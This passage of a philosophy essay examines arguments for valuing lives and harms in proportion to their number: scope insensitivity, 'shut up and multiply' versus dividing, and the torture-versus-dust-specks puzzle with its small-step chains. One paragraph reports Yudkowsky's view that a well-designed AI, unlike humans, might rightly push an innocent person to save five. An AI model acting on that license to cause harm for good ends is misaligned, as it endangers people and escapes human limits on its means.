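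A commenter on one of Wei Dai's posts made, in passing, a better argument from the total to proportion. If the value of the world grew with the square root of its population, the curve would still be almost straight over the short stretch that matters to someone saving lives today, who is adding to a total of about eight billion. Saving 50,000 people would be ten times as good as saving 5,000, to within about two parts in a million. It is therefore safe to multiply in nearly every decision that a donor or a government will make, even if value levels off in the long run. The commenter also noted that a curve can be straight over a short stretch and still bend over a long one. On the same square-root scale, a future population 10,000 times as large as today's would be worth only 100 times as much. The argument therefore strongly supports multiplying when the choice is about malaria nets, but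 gives little support for doing so with the huge future populations that Bostrom counts.

### One and one and one

Yudkowsky's remaining argument does imply that the value of saving lives is strictly proportional to the number saved. He claimed that the value of saving a life here doesn't depend on how many lives exist on the other side of the planet or the universe, so saving a fourth life adds as much value as saving each of the first three.

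If *V*(*n*) is the value of saving *n* lives, the claim is that

*V*(*n* + 1) − *V*(*n*) = *c*

for every *n*, where *c* is the value of a single life. Starting from *V*(0) = 0, it follows that *V*(*n*) = *cn*, so saving a million lives is worth exactly a million times as much as saving one. Nothing is wrong with the derivation, but the premise is nearly the same as the conclusion. Anyone who thinks that additional lives matter less will simply deny that *c* stays constant.

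A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A million is made out of a million ones*, states the same idea in its title. It notes that many people have cried at a film about the death of one dog, while nobody sits in a room crying about tuberculosis, which kills over a million people a year. It argues that readers who see what a million consists of should recognize that a million deaths are a million times worse than one. But the title is true of a million of anything, including things whose value doesn't grow in proportion to their number. If someone visited the same museum a million times, the last visit would be unlikely to be as good as the first.

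Lives are different because they belong to different people. The millionth person a vaccine saves has as much to lose as the first, and doesn't enjoy being alive any less because 999,999 others were saved too. This is a strong reason, probably the best one, to value lives in strict proportion to their number, and it doesn't depend on the bird surveys. It also explains why Yudkowsky could treat one person's experiences differently. In the comments under his post, he agreed that fifty years of torture for one person is worse than the sum of its seconds, because he wanted strict addition only across people.

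Some people will still reject the premise. They might think it matters more to save the last hundred members of a people, with their language and songs, than to save a hundred inhabitants of Tokyo. Yudkowsky himself didn't always find it easy to ignore what exists far away. In the discussion under "One Life Against the World", he suggested that if the universe is so large that everyone who could exist already does, then decisions about creating people should depend on the average standard of living rather than the number of people, though he admitted that the subject still confused him. He was talking about creating lives, not saving them, but anyone making the argument about extinction eventually has to count both.

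Philosophers and economists also have an argument for adding up well-being that doesn't rely on any bias. In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, Holden Karnofsky calls utilitarianism the best candidate for an "other-centered ethics", one based as far as possible on what other people need and want. He says it follows from some simple assumptions, citing a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if each person's preferences and society's preferences all obey the standard rules for choices under risk, and society is never against what everybody prefers, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual well-being. If everyone has equal weight, helping twice as many people by the same amount counts twice as much. The theorem deserves more attention in this debate than it usually gets, but it assumes a fixed group of people, so it doesn't settle how to count people who may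 never exist. Karnofsky also defends utilitarianism only for certain kinds of decisions.

### Shut up and divide

Wei Dai accepted that scope insensitivity was crazy but drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. In the winter of 2009–10, many people on LessWrong were discussing whether Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder, was innocent. Dai wondered why he wasn't interested. In "Shut Up and Divide?" he explained that he had noticed how limited his concern for humanity was, and had decided that it made no sense to care much about random individuals he came across. He had scaled his concern for everyone down to one person, instead of scaling up his concern for one person as Yudkowsky had.

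Both methods remove the inconsistency. If someone's concern for one stranger is *c* and their concern for *N* strangers is *C*, strict proportion requires that *C* = *Nc*. They can keep *c* and multiply to raise *C*, or keep *C* and divide to lower *c*. The bird survey shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a shopper who offered the average 0.044 cents per bird for 200,000 birds later finds an oiled bird on a beach, and values their time at a dollar a minute. If they divide, they should spend less than a thirtieth of a second on the bird.

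Dai didn't recommend this. He wrote that the two methods couldn't both be right, and that he found it hard to say what made one better than the other. In *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022), he returned to the question and said the argument wasn't conclusive, but suggested that many effective altruists trusted their foundations too much because they had never heard it. Effective altruists' replies are some of the most interesting writing on this premise.

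One was that people want to care more than they do. A commenter said that he often has no wish to help strangers but "wants to want to", and that he has no matching wish to care less. This is a difference between multiplying and dividing, at least for people like him. He also admitted that when he argued for effective altruism, he would ask people to generalize their occasional desire to help a stranger, but never their much more common lack of interest.

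Another commenter argued that feelings about small numbers are more trustworthy because they evolved, and worked, in tribes of at most a few hundred people. Someone objected that a taste for sugar also worked in the conditions where it evolved, and that nobody should generalize it by drinking as much corn syrup as they can. Dai added that early humans also raided their neighbours. If evolved feelings are to be scaled up, it isn't clear why that should include compassion for the tribe but not contempt for outsiders.

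A more philosophical reply was that people love their friends for qualities worth loving, and that strangers have such qualities too. On this view, knowing someone well is a way of finding out how much a person matters. Dai doubted that affection works like this. He pointed out that fathers care about children they have never seen, and that married couples fall out of love even though they know each other better every year.

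Dai also asked what 100 random people would do if a machine could change their emotions to make them care much more about humanity or much less about strangers. He doubted that most would choose to care more. His opponent answered that most would leave their brains alone because brain modification is frightening, but that practically none would choose to care less. That answer seems right, and it counts against dividing. But it doesn't support multiplying all the way, because wanting to care somewhat more about strangers is much weaker than wanting to care eight billion times as much about everyone as about one person.

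The best reason to trust the feeling for one bird over the feeling for 200,000 is that people can picture one bird but not 200,000, and a feeling that doesn't reflect most of the birds is poor evidence of how much they all matter. But the picture of one soaked and exhausted bird may also provoke more concern than one bird deserves. Both feelings could be wrong, in which case neither *c* nor *C* is a reliable starting point.

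### Why nobody multiplies films

Dai had already compared scope insensitivity with boredom in a September 2009 post. People won't pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times as to see it once, nor will they pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred strangers as to save one. Yudkowsky called the second pattern an error, but elsewhere he treated boredom as a gift of evolution that people should protect. Dai proposed that anyone who argues for valuing lives in proportion to their number should check that the argument doesn't also require them to watch the same film a hundred times.

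The idea that saving lives is good because it feels good fails this test, since films feel good too. Yudkowsky's claim that the brain can't multiply by eight also fails it. Dai noted that brains multiply by eight fairly easily in other contexts, and that scope insensitivity starts with numbers as low as two. He thought it was more likely an adaptation than an arithmetic error. One reader answered that exact arithmetic is a late invention and that the brain natively handles only rough quantities. Dai replied that his point was different, because multiplying isn't the function of the part of the brain that produces concern. If he is right, calling scope insensitivity an error requires a view of how concern ought to work, which is again the moral question.

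The argument from separate people passes the test. As one commenter observed, showing one film a hundred times is comparable to saving the same person a hundred times. Saving a hundred different strangers is more like showing a hundred different films, each with its own audience.

Dai guessed that, after careful reflection, people would choose to become more empathetic, but not so much that their concern grew in strict proportion to the number of people affected. If it did, they might sacrifice everything else they valued to help random strangers, who care little about them in return.

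### Distrusting intuitions about large numbers

The closest argument to Yudkowsky's in academic philosophy appeared in 2008, the same year as his slogan, when Michael Huemer defended what Derek Parfit had called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even if everyone's life in it was barely worth living. Most people find this very hard to accept. Huemer replied, in part, that they can't grasp large numbers. Beyond a certain size, all populations seem about equally big to them, so their intuition doesn't reflect the extra people who are supposed to make up for the lower quality of life.

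Huemer used this bias to weaken an objection to his conclusion, and he argued for the conclusion itself separately. People can easily miss this difference when the argument becomes a slogan. Showing that someone's intuition about 200,000 birds is unreliable removes a reason for thinking that the birds matter little, but it doesn't give them a reason to think that the birds matter exactly 100 times as much as 2,000 would.

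Theron Pummer questioned the debunking in 2013. He asked whether any number of mild hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, could be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Many people say no, and a common reply is that they can't imagine enough hangnails. Pummer argued that their answer has decent intuitive support that doesn't depend on imagining or grasping huge numbers.

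People can be sure of something about a trillion things without picturing them all. Anyone can see, for example, that adding even numbers will never produce an odd one. A person who says no to the hangnails may be making a judgement of that kind about what hangnails are, and if so, it's no use telling them that a trillion is larger than they think. They may still be wrong, but showing that would take a different argument.

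Pointing out the bias is therefore most useful against people who have failed to notice a number, such as shoppers who give the same answer for 2,000 and 200,000 birds and would be embarrassed to see the two questions side by side. It is a much weaker argument against someone who has considered the number and denies that it matters in proportion.

### What the rule asks of a person

Taken literally, the duty in "One Life Against the World" rules out even buying a coffee. Yudkowsky's advice became much easier to follow over the next two years. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), he described seeing a parked station wagon with its trunk open and knocking on the owner's door to tell them. He couldn't honestly claim this was the best use of sixty seconds for someone who already worked at a non-profit. But the owner thanked him, he felt he had done his good deed for the day, and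 he suspected his altruism would fade if he kept walking past such problems.

He called this warm feeling "fuzzies" and used "utilons" for units of good done. A donation meant to buy both gets less of each for the money. He wrote that a $10 million cheque to a breast-cancer charity gives the donor less joy than being there when one person's life turns around, and probably does far less good than the same sum given to some neglected charity. He advised a new billionaire to spend at least 20 times as much on utilons as on fuzzies, and people with less money to get their fuzzies cheaply, perhaps at a soup kitchen. In his view, donors should shut up and multiply only when spending the money set aside for utilons.

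The ratio of 20 to 1 isn't derived from anything; he thought that 5% seemed a reasonable overhead for staying altruistic. The rule compares ways of helping, but it doesn't determine how much of their money or life someone should devote to helping at all, which for most people is the question with the most at stake. A commenter who ran the website of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a large part of their income, suggested doing the hard thinking about once a year, setting up regular donations, and then living on the rest without agonizing over purchases like haircuts.

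Soares (2014), in *On caring*, followed the multiplication further. He wrote that he can't feel the difference between a star as big as a million Earths and one as big as a billion. His "care-o-meter" has the same problem, because it works for about 150 people and stops there. He illustrated what to do about this with Daniel, a student who meets a fundraiser for oiled birds after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Daniel imagines finding one bird on the beach and decides that he would gladly spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to do so. He then multiplies by the number of birds and discovers, with growing horror, that he cares about them to the tune of at least two months' hard work or $50,000. (At $3 each, that is nearly 17,000 birds. Washing them would take over 830 hours, so they would be two very hard months.)

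But Daniel doesn't donate the $50,000. He does the same multiplication for hunger, disease, war and the future of humanity, and finds that he cares about each of them far more than his money could cover. By the end he can't spare even $3 for one bird, although he still thinks the bird is worth it. This is an odd result for a method that began with his willingness to pay. Because every cause now deserves more than he owns, he can't use the multiplied figures as prices. He can only use them to rank the causes and start with the largest, and the bird he actually felt something for ranks near the bottom.

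Soares was also much gentler than Yudkowsky had been in 2007. He thought guilt was a poor long-term motivator, and he told readers that they didn't have to share his view to be good people. He wrote that courage means doing the right thing while afraid, and that caring about the world means acting on its problems even when the feeling doesn't come. This corrects the common misunderstanding that the rule requires people to feel eight billion times as much. They only have to act on a number they can't feel, though that is still hard.

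### A limit on means

In "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky wrote that the primary thing was to help others, "whatever the means". Nine months later, in October 2008, he published "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", which takes much of that back. He thought that humans had evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. In this respect, the human brain is "corrupted hardware". When seizing power or murdering someone seems to do more good than harm, that impression is weak evidence that it would.

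Yudkowsky's solution was to adopt flat rules, such as not cheating to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He then considered the philosophers' case in which the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push an innocent person in front of it. He considered it a dodge to answer that humans can never be certain enough of such facts, and that the question therefore makes sense only for other kinds of minds. Every legal system, he argued, has to accept jailing some innocent people in order to catch the guilty. But he kept flat rules for humans, and said that he did not rob banks to fund his altruistic projects or push people in front of trains.

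He didn't extend the rule to machines. A well-designed AI would have no evolved tendency to be corrupted by power, he argued, so he would not be alarmed if it had only those two options and judged it wiser to push the one person. The ban is part of the same theory as the multiplication, because people who reason that the end justifies the means do terrible damage and will get better results by refusing to reason that way. He called this "reflective consequentialism".

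The limit rules out theft and murder, but it hardly affects someone who is deciding which charity to support. Yudkowsky's reason for the limit also applies to that decision. To multiply, a person first has to estimate how many lives a project would save and how likely it is to work, and the brain can bias those estimates in the person's favour as easily as it biases their sense of who deserves power. People who calculate that their own organization is the best cause in the world should be at least a little suspicious of the result, and Yudkowsky worked for one of the organizations that his arithmetic favoured. He had presumably joined it because he already thought the cause was important, so this doesn't show that he was wrong. An estimate of how much one small non-profit lowers the risk of extinction is also far harder to check than an estimate for mosquito nets, where other people can count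 the nets and the children who survive.

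## Torture versus dust specks and the argument by small steps

The claim that equal harms add up does not yet cover harms of different sizes. On 30 October 2007, three months before he set out his seven claims, Yudkowsky asked readers of Overcoming Bias to compare a very great harm with the smallest one he could think of. In one outcome, a single person is tortured for fifty years with no hope of relief. In the other, 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye, which irritates it for a fraction of a second, barely long enough to notice, before they blink it away. Yudkowsky ruled out further effects such as car crashes, and neither event would happen to the reader.

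The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3^3 = 27. Two arrows stack the powers:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows repeat the stacking, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits. A tower of five is larger than a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol (10^100) zeros.

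Yudkowsky wrote that he thought the answer was obvious but didn't say what it was. He explained in the comments that he expected other people to find a different answer obvious and didn't want to influence them. After 26 comments, Hanson wrote that the obvious answer was torture and that nobody else had dared to say so, but two people already had, and one of them pointed this out. Yudkowsky eventually agreed with Hanson, but most commenters chose the specks. Hanson was disturbed to be in the minority, though a little comforted that he and Yudkowsky seemed to know decision theory better than most. Someone replied, somewhat exasperated, that moral philosophy was one relevant kind of expertise.

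### Why readers chose the specks

Many readers counted a speck as zero harm, so 3^^^3 specks also added up to zero. Someone tested them by asking whether they would pay a penny to prevent all the specks. Several would, which suggests that they gave the specks some weight, though one of them was mainly worried about unintended consequences. Another reader wouldn't pay, because avoiding a speck wasn't worth the effort of deciding. Counting a speck as zero doesn't remove the problem, though. Yudkowsky chose the speck as the least bad thing that can happen to a person, so anyone who rounds it down to nothing can replace it with something slightly worse, such as a stubbed toe, and face the same question.

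Other readers agreed that a speck is bad but denied that harms to different people add up. They argued that nobody experiences more than one speck. A commenter made the same point almost two decades later, in the discussion of *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, calling a trillion specks in a trillion eyes a trillion isolated events. One reader in 2007 suggested that a situation is only as bad as the worst thing that happens to anyone in it. That rule favors the specks, but it also implies that torturing everyone on Earth for 49 years is better than torturing one person for 50, which hardly anyone believes.

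A milder proposal was that harms add up, but at a falling rate. Yudkowsky answered that the total would have to be almost flat, and the size of the number shows why. Taking a logarithm (in base 3) removes just one three from the tower. Someone could take the logarithm a trillion times over and still be left with a tower of more than six trillion threes. The total therefore needs a ceiling. One reader supplied one by ranking the victims and giving the *n*th a weight of 1/*n*², because

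1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64,

which makes 3^^^3 equal specks less than twice as bad as one. The trouble with a ceiling is that my speck then matters less if enough people elsewhere have specks too. A defender of torture joked that he could change such a person's priorities by keeping a googol of sufferers in a sealed box in the next galaxy.

Some people distrusted their judgement about any number this large. One participant in *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion rereading the post, wrote that his moral judgement "does not accept" 3^^^3 specks as an input. Others had no such difficulty, including a reader in 2007 who said he would still choose the specks if their number were infinite. He, at least, had not simply overlooked how many there were.

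Commenters kept raising side effects, although Yudkowsky had excluded them. If one speck in a hundred billion causes a fatal crash, the specks kill an enormous number of people, and the case for torture becomes easy. In the 2011 discussion, one member calculated that making this much dust would use up whole universes of matter. Another replied that a person who objects to every detail, and remains unconvinced after each correction, hasn't yet given his real objection, and the first member retracted his comment.

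Some people refused to answer. One compared the question to an inkblot, and another to asking whether it is better to kill Santa Claus or the Easter Bunny. A more careful critic argued that people should withhold judgement when they have good reason to distrust it and no need to decide. Yudkowsky replied that people nearly always have reason to distrust their judgement and have to choose anyway. He compared the puzzle to an input that crashes a computer program, which reveals a flaw even if no user would type it. The critic was willing to report the bug but didn't see why that meant he had to pick an option. This seems fair as a reply about what to do, but the puzzle tested general claims about adding up harms, and anyone who relies on those claims needs to know whether they fail here.

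Yudkowsky thought scope insensitivity was the main instinct behind choosing specks. One commenter objected that this diagnosis assumes people are attempting a utilitarian sum and getting it wrong. People ordinarily disregard harms below a certain size, however many others suffer them too, and that might be a considered view rather than a mistake in multiplication.

### What LessWrong's members thought

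LessWrong's 2012 member survey, which drew 1,195 responses, included the puzzle. There too, more respondents chose specks (435) than torture, even though the site was built around Yudkowsky's writing.

Wildeford (2012), in *LessWrong Survey Results*, compared 636 respondents' answers with their moral theories. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, chose torture more often than people who put moral rules or virtues first. If answers and theories were unrelated, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. Wildeford at first called the result so surprising that he suspected a mistake in the data. A reader asked why it was surprising, since Yudkowsky's argument predicted it, and Wildeford admitted he had read the relationship backwards.

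In another reader's breakdown of the same survey, 41% of the 560 consequentialists who answered disagreed with Yudkowsky and chose specks, compared with 65% of 116 virtue ethicists and 67% of 36 people who believe in strict moral rules. Some of the rest may have been undecided rather than in favor of torture. Consequentialism only requires people to judge by outcomes, and leaves open how to add up the harms. According to an analysis posted under Wildeford's article, the consequentialists had also read more of Yudkowsky's posts and been to more LessWrong meetups. Some of them may therefore have chosen torture because they had read the argument for it, not because of their moral theory.

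### From fifty years to one second

Yudkowsky made that argument in "Circular Altruism", where he replaced 3^^^3 with a googolplex, which was large enough for his purpose. He began with a choice between torturing one person for fifty years and torturing a googol people for one second less than fifty years each. He presumed that everyone would choose to torture the one person, and said he gave up on anyone who wouldn't. Similarly, he argued, people should prefer torturing a googol people for 49.9999999 years to torturing a googol squared for 49.9999998 years.

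Each step makes the suffering very slightly milder and multiplies the number of victims by a googol (10^100). A googolplex is 10^(10^100), which allows 10^98 such steps. The last step compares one speck each for a googolplex people with two specks each for a googolplex divided by a googol people. People who prefer fewer victims at every step, but prefer the specks to the torture, have circular preferences. Yudkowsky compared them to someone driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, who may enjoy the trip but ends up where they started.

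It helps to work out how much of the googolplex the torture uses up. Fifty years is about 1.58 billion seconds, so cutting one second at a time takes about 1.58 billion steps to reach a single second of torture. The number of victims is then

(10^100)^(1.58 × 10^9) = 10^(1.58 × 10^11).

This number has 158 billion digits, which would fill around fifty million pages. A googolplex has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Everyone in the chain is still being tortured, if only for a second. Nearly all of the 10^98 steps are left, and they have to lead from that second of torture to a dust speck.

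A LessWrong reader later proposed a much shorter chain of ten steps. Here are some of its stages, with the total amount of torture in each.

| People | Torture for each | Total years of torture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 10,000 |
| 10^6 | 1 year | 10^6 |
| 10^12 | 1 week | about 2 × 10^10 |
| 10^18 | 1 hour | about 10^14 |
| 10^21 | 1 minute | about 2 × 10^15 |
| 10^30 | 1 second | about 3 × 10^22 |

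Total suffering rises at every step, but larger steps are easier to refuse. One reader thought it better for 10^30 people to suffer for a second than for fewer people to suffer for a minute, because a second of pain is much easier to recover from. Someone who had lived with chronic pain wrote that an hour of it was different in kind from a day. Another member replied that the chain could go from a day to a minute one second at a time, with a googolplex-fold increase in victims at each step. That reply is hard to answer, because anyone who thinks a day is different in kind from an hour will struggle to say which second makes the difference.

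The short chain is weakest at its last step, from a second of torture to a millisecond, which its author equated with the effect of a dust speck. A critic objected that a millisecond of torture may not be possible, since hardly anything can happen in a brain in that time. Gowder had raised a similar doubt in 2007 about the shortest torture a person could experience, writing that lasting a while is part of what makes something torture.

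### From torture to a speck

The chain can get past this difficulty by making the pain milder instead of shorter. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines one person in scalding water at 200 degrees. He argues that it would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people at 199.98. If he means Fahrenheit, it takes 9,000 such steps to reach 110 degrees, about as hot as an uncomfortable bath. By then there are 10^18,000 people in the water, far fewer than a googolplex.

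Pain might not vary smoothly as temperature does. A commenter under the essay argued that a speck and torture activate different nerve fibres and brain circuits, and that no number of weak signals will ever produce a strong one. This explains why a speck can't turn into agony, but the argument only compares how bad two outcomes are. Mild discomfort for many people might be worse than agony for one, though none of the many feels agony. And even if there are separate pain fibres, they don't all start firing at once. In 2007, one defender of choosing torture predicted that his opponents would never find a single neuron whose firing made the decisive difference.

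Bentham's Bulldog has a better argument against the view that there is a special level of pain which no number of lesser pains can outweigh. Suppose one person suffers pain at exactly that level for ten minutes. Shorten the pain by a second, and give it to 100,000 times as many people. Repeat this until each person suffers for one second. Then replace each person's second with ten minutes of pain that is almost imperceptibly milder. Nobody would accept this trade for themselves, since the pain lasts 600 times as long and feels practically the same. If each change makes things worse, a large number of pains just below the special level is worse than the original ten minutes at it. To avoid this conclusion, believers in the special level have to reject either one of the one-second cuts or the final trade, and neither looks like a natural place to stop.

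The chain can also start from the mild end. In the 2011 discussion, one member asked whether it would be worse for one person to hear a second of quiet static on a television or for everyone on Earth to get a dust speck. Most people would presumably say the specks. If so, it is hard to see why the answer should change when *n* people hear static and seven billion times *n* get specks. Static can then be compared in the same way with something slightly worse, and so on up to torture. No step in this chain is an obvious place for the enormous gap people feel when they compare a speck directly with torture.

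### What the argument assumes

Stripped of its examples, the argument has three premises:

1. At each step, making a harm slightly milder and giving it to vastly more people makes things worse.
2. "Worse than" is transitive: whenever A is worse than B, and B than C, A is also worse than C.
3. A finite number of steps leads from fifty years of torture to dust specks, with no more victims at the end than the puzzle allows.

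If we add that more specks are never better than fewer, it follows that 3^^^3 specks are worse than the torture. The argument is valid, so anyone who prefers the specks has to deny a premise, and philosophers have attacked each of the first two.

The first premise, which Bentham's Bulldog calls Replacement, is much weaker than additivity. Even if harm grows only with the square root of the number of victims, multiplying the victims by a googol makes the harm 10^50 times greater, which easily outweighs a second less of torture. So people can accept the whole argument and still deny that two equal harms are exactly twice as bad as one. They would have to accept only that some number of specks outweighs a torture, and the case for preventing extinction requires a stronger claim.

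The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with B. They will pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, which leaves them with what they started with and three cents poorer. Bentham's Bulldog grants that there are subtle ways to escape the pump, but he thinks they require people to care about how they got an option or what they might be offered next. A simpler argument is that if something gets worse twice, it ought to be worse at the end than at the beginning.

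Both sides rely on intuition here, a point Yudkowsky attributes to Gowder in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. Bentham's Bulldog argues that intuitions about general principles deserve more trust than intuitions about particular cases. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time and a true principle covers 100 cases, it will seem wrong in about ten of them, so we should expect some apparent counterexamples. But a false principle can look similar. One that fails in five of the 100 cases will seem wrong in about fourteen (90% of the five and 10% of the other 95). A strong counterexample should therefore still worry the principle's defenders, particularly when most people who hear it agree.

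### Rearranging who suffers

Another member of the 2011 discussion offered an argument that doesn't require adding up pain. Suppose that Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dianne start with different levels of pain, and that a speck raises a person's pain by one unit. Either Bob, Charlie and Dianne each get a speck, or Alice suffers something three units worse.

| | Start | Specks for the other three | Large harm to Alice |
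|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Charlie | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dianne | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Either way, the four people end up at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The outcomes differ only in who ends up at which number, so someone who cares about everyone equally has no reason to prefer the specks. The original version uses a trillion people, with torture a trillion units worse than no pain. Giving each of the others a speck then leads to the same distribution of suffering as torturing one person. With another trillion people, spread out in the same way, the specks are as bad as two tortures.

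This argument is better than its obscurity suggests, but it works only if the victims start at every level of pain from comfort to agony. If they all start comfortable, the specks leave nobody in agony, and one critic said he would still choose the specks in that case. The author answered that among 3^^^3 ordinary people there would be plenty at every level. That's probably true, but it changes the question to whether to give specks to people who are already in torment, which few readers had in mind. The argument also assumes that only people's final levels of pain matter, not how much any one person loses. Someone who objects to imposing a huge loss on Alice would reject that assumption.

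### A tiny risk for everyone

A separate argument in the comments starts from what each person should want for themselves. If the torturer picks the victim at random from the 3^^^3 people, each person faces a choice between a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of torture and a certain speck. People take far larger risks when going out to buy a pint of milk. On this argument, if everyone would take the chance, torturing one person is better than giving them all specks.

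A version that a later commenter credited to James Miller adds the option of blinking to keep the speck out. Nearly everyone would blink, but closing their eyes for an instant makes them slightly easier to kidnap, which raises their chance of being tortured by far more than 1 in 3^^^3. So they already accept a greater risk of torture than the lottery's to avoid a speck. Some readers questioned whether blinking makes kidnapping more likely, but the argument works equally well with any small everyday risk.

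The argument assumes that a small enough chance of a great harm is always preferable to a certain small harm. Yudkowsky accepted this without reservation in his list of seven claims, although a similar series of trades between probability and reward, which he called the Lifespan Dilemma, later troubled him. The argument also assumes that if each person would choose a gamble beforehand, the outcome is better when everyone takes it. One commenter objected that treating the choice as an individual gamble hides the fact that somebody will certainly be tortured. Each person can be right to take the gamble, but the result is still that one person is tortured for fifty years and everyone else only avoids a speck.

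Asking the same people a different question can give the opposite result. Several readers proposed a vote in which everyone says whether they would accept a speck to save a stranger from torture. Presumably almost all of them would. But each voter is agreeing to bear only one speck, so the vote is no better at showing that 3^^^3 specks matter less in total than the torture. It does show that what people would accept for themselves can't settle the puzzle without a view about how to combine their answers.

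Bentham's Bulldog takes a version of the risk argument from Huemer, the defender of the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagines a choice between sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe and a 1 in *N* chance of preventing one torture, where *N* is unimaginably large. Sparing the toes seems clearly better. He then supposes that *N* separate galaxies face the same choice, and that what happens in one doesn't affect which option is better in another. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, it should be better in all of them together, even though the other option would prevent one torture on average.

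"On average" matters here, because with *N* independent chances there is about a 37% probability that no torture is prevented anywhere. With ten times as many galaxies, though, the probability of preventing at least one torture is above 99.99%. The harder question is whether people should reach a verdict on all the galaxies by judging each one separately, when a torture is extremely unlikely in any given galaxy but almost certain in at least one of them. Someone who already thinks that no number of stubbed toes can outweigh a torture has a reason to consider the combined outcome first.

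### A test of commitment and an accusation

On LessWrong, choosing torture became a sign that someone was willing to follow an argument to an unpleasant conclusion. One early commenter was shocked at how many people had chosen it, and warned against holding unorthodox views to show off as a hardcore rationalist. Another replied that people should be equally wary of choosing the orthodox answer for fear of causing outrage. A third said he had volunteered to be the victim, and someone bet ten "credibility units" that Yudkowsky would publicly admit he was wrong. In 2011, a participant in the rereading wrote that the answer was a plain yes to torture and that he saw little sense in any argument more complicated than multiplication. That attitude probably did some harm to the case for torture, because the argument from small steps is much better than multiplication alone.

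One of the people who developed the small-steps argument in 2007 was uneasy about persuading others to choose torture. He hoped that these ideas would "never get argued out of context", but they did. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around Yudkowsky and Bostrom, described the puzzle as a case of Yudkowsky telling people to do the moral arithmetic, and added that most philosophers would vehemently object. Bentham's Bulldog, who quotes the passage, calls it extremely misleading because it omits the argument and the fact that every answer to the puzzle has a strange implication. He also names Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson as philosophers who agree with Yudkowsky but have no utilitarian sympathies.

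Torres reports the conclusion accurately, and the views of three philosophers are weak evidence of what most philosophers think. But someone who read only that passage would conclude, unfairly, that Yudkowsky offered only a slogan. They could also easily think that he had defended torturing people. The puzzle is about which of two outcomes is worse, and someone can think that 3^^^3 specks are worse and still refuse to torture anyone. Yudkowsky's own rule against doing terrible things for good ends seems to require that refusal.

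## Objections to adding up tiny harms

Philosophers were arguing about cases like the dust specks ten years before Yudkowsky wrote about them. In "Comparing Harms" (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that enough mild headaches are worse than one person's death. He pointed out that a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives, yet few people think a government is wrong to allow higher speeds. The gain is mostly convenience, a few minutes at a time, for a very large number of people.

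T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example on the other side in 1998. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. His rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should do it however many people are watching. If annoyances add up without limit, a large enough audience makes it right to leave Jones there until the match ends. As James Hart observes, the same would be true if each viewer would otherwise suffer only a fleeting itch.

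Around the same time, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin were building chains of small steps much like Yudkowsky's. In some of these chains, one person feels all the pain, which gets slightly milder and lasts much longer at each step. These are a problem for readers who prefer the specks only because they fall in different people's eyes, because many people still refuse to say that a long enough itch is worse for one person than years of torture.

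### Harms that outrank others

Someone can keep preferring the specks by giving torture lexical priority, so that no number of specks can outweigh it. Dictionaries order words this way, since the second letter matters only when the first is the same. But then some step in the chain must fail, because the slightly milder pain is not as bad as what came before, no matter how many people suffer it.

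Elif, a commenter on the March 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog, defended this view. Elif pointed to the separate nerve fibres for specks and torture, and also suggested that pain comes in distinct levels, perhaps five, from background noise that never reaches awareness to an agony in which the mind breaks down. An animal needs to know whether to ignore something, deal with it or drop everything, and finer distinctions would do little to help it survive. On this account, pains within a level add up, but no amount of pain at one level outweighs any pain at the level above.

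Yudkowsky had answered this kind of view in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. He argued that if one kind of harm had such priority, the lesser kind would never affect any decision. He credited Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, with the same point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose first law is never to harm a human or let one come to harm. If a robot put this law strictly first, its other laws would never affect what it did, because some tiny risk to a human would always determine its choice.

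People don't behave as if anything had this kind of priority. Yudkowsky noted that people who insist no amount of money is worth a life still drive an extra mile to save $10. They also sneeze without calling a doctor, though the call might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them. Someone who paid $1,000 for that chance would value their life at a quadrillion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year. Yudkowsky suspected that people talk about unlimited value partly because an unconditional promise sounds more trustworthy.

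Another commenter pressed Elif on this point, first asking whether Elif would accept the painless death of people who would otherwise face a greater than one-in-a-trillion risk of a minute of excruciating pain. The commenter estimated that people in rich countries face at least 86,000 times that risk each year from road accidents alone. Elif said yes, but admitted that this would be a non-starter in public. The answer also relied on Elif's belief that nobody is left to miss anything after a painless death. Later, Elif said that preventing a 10^-100 chance of one second of pain at the highest level was better than preventing 10^100 years of certain pain at the level below, as long as those years were made up of unconnected moments and the pain didn't build up.

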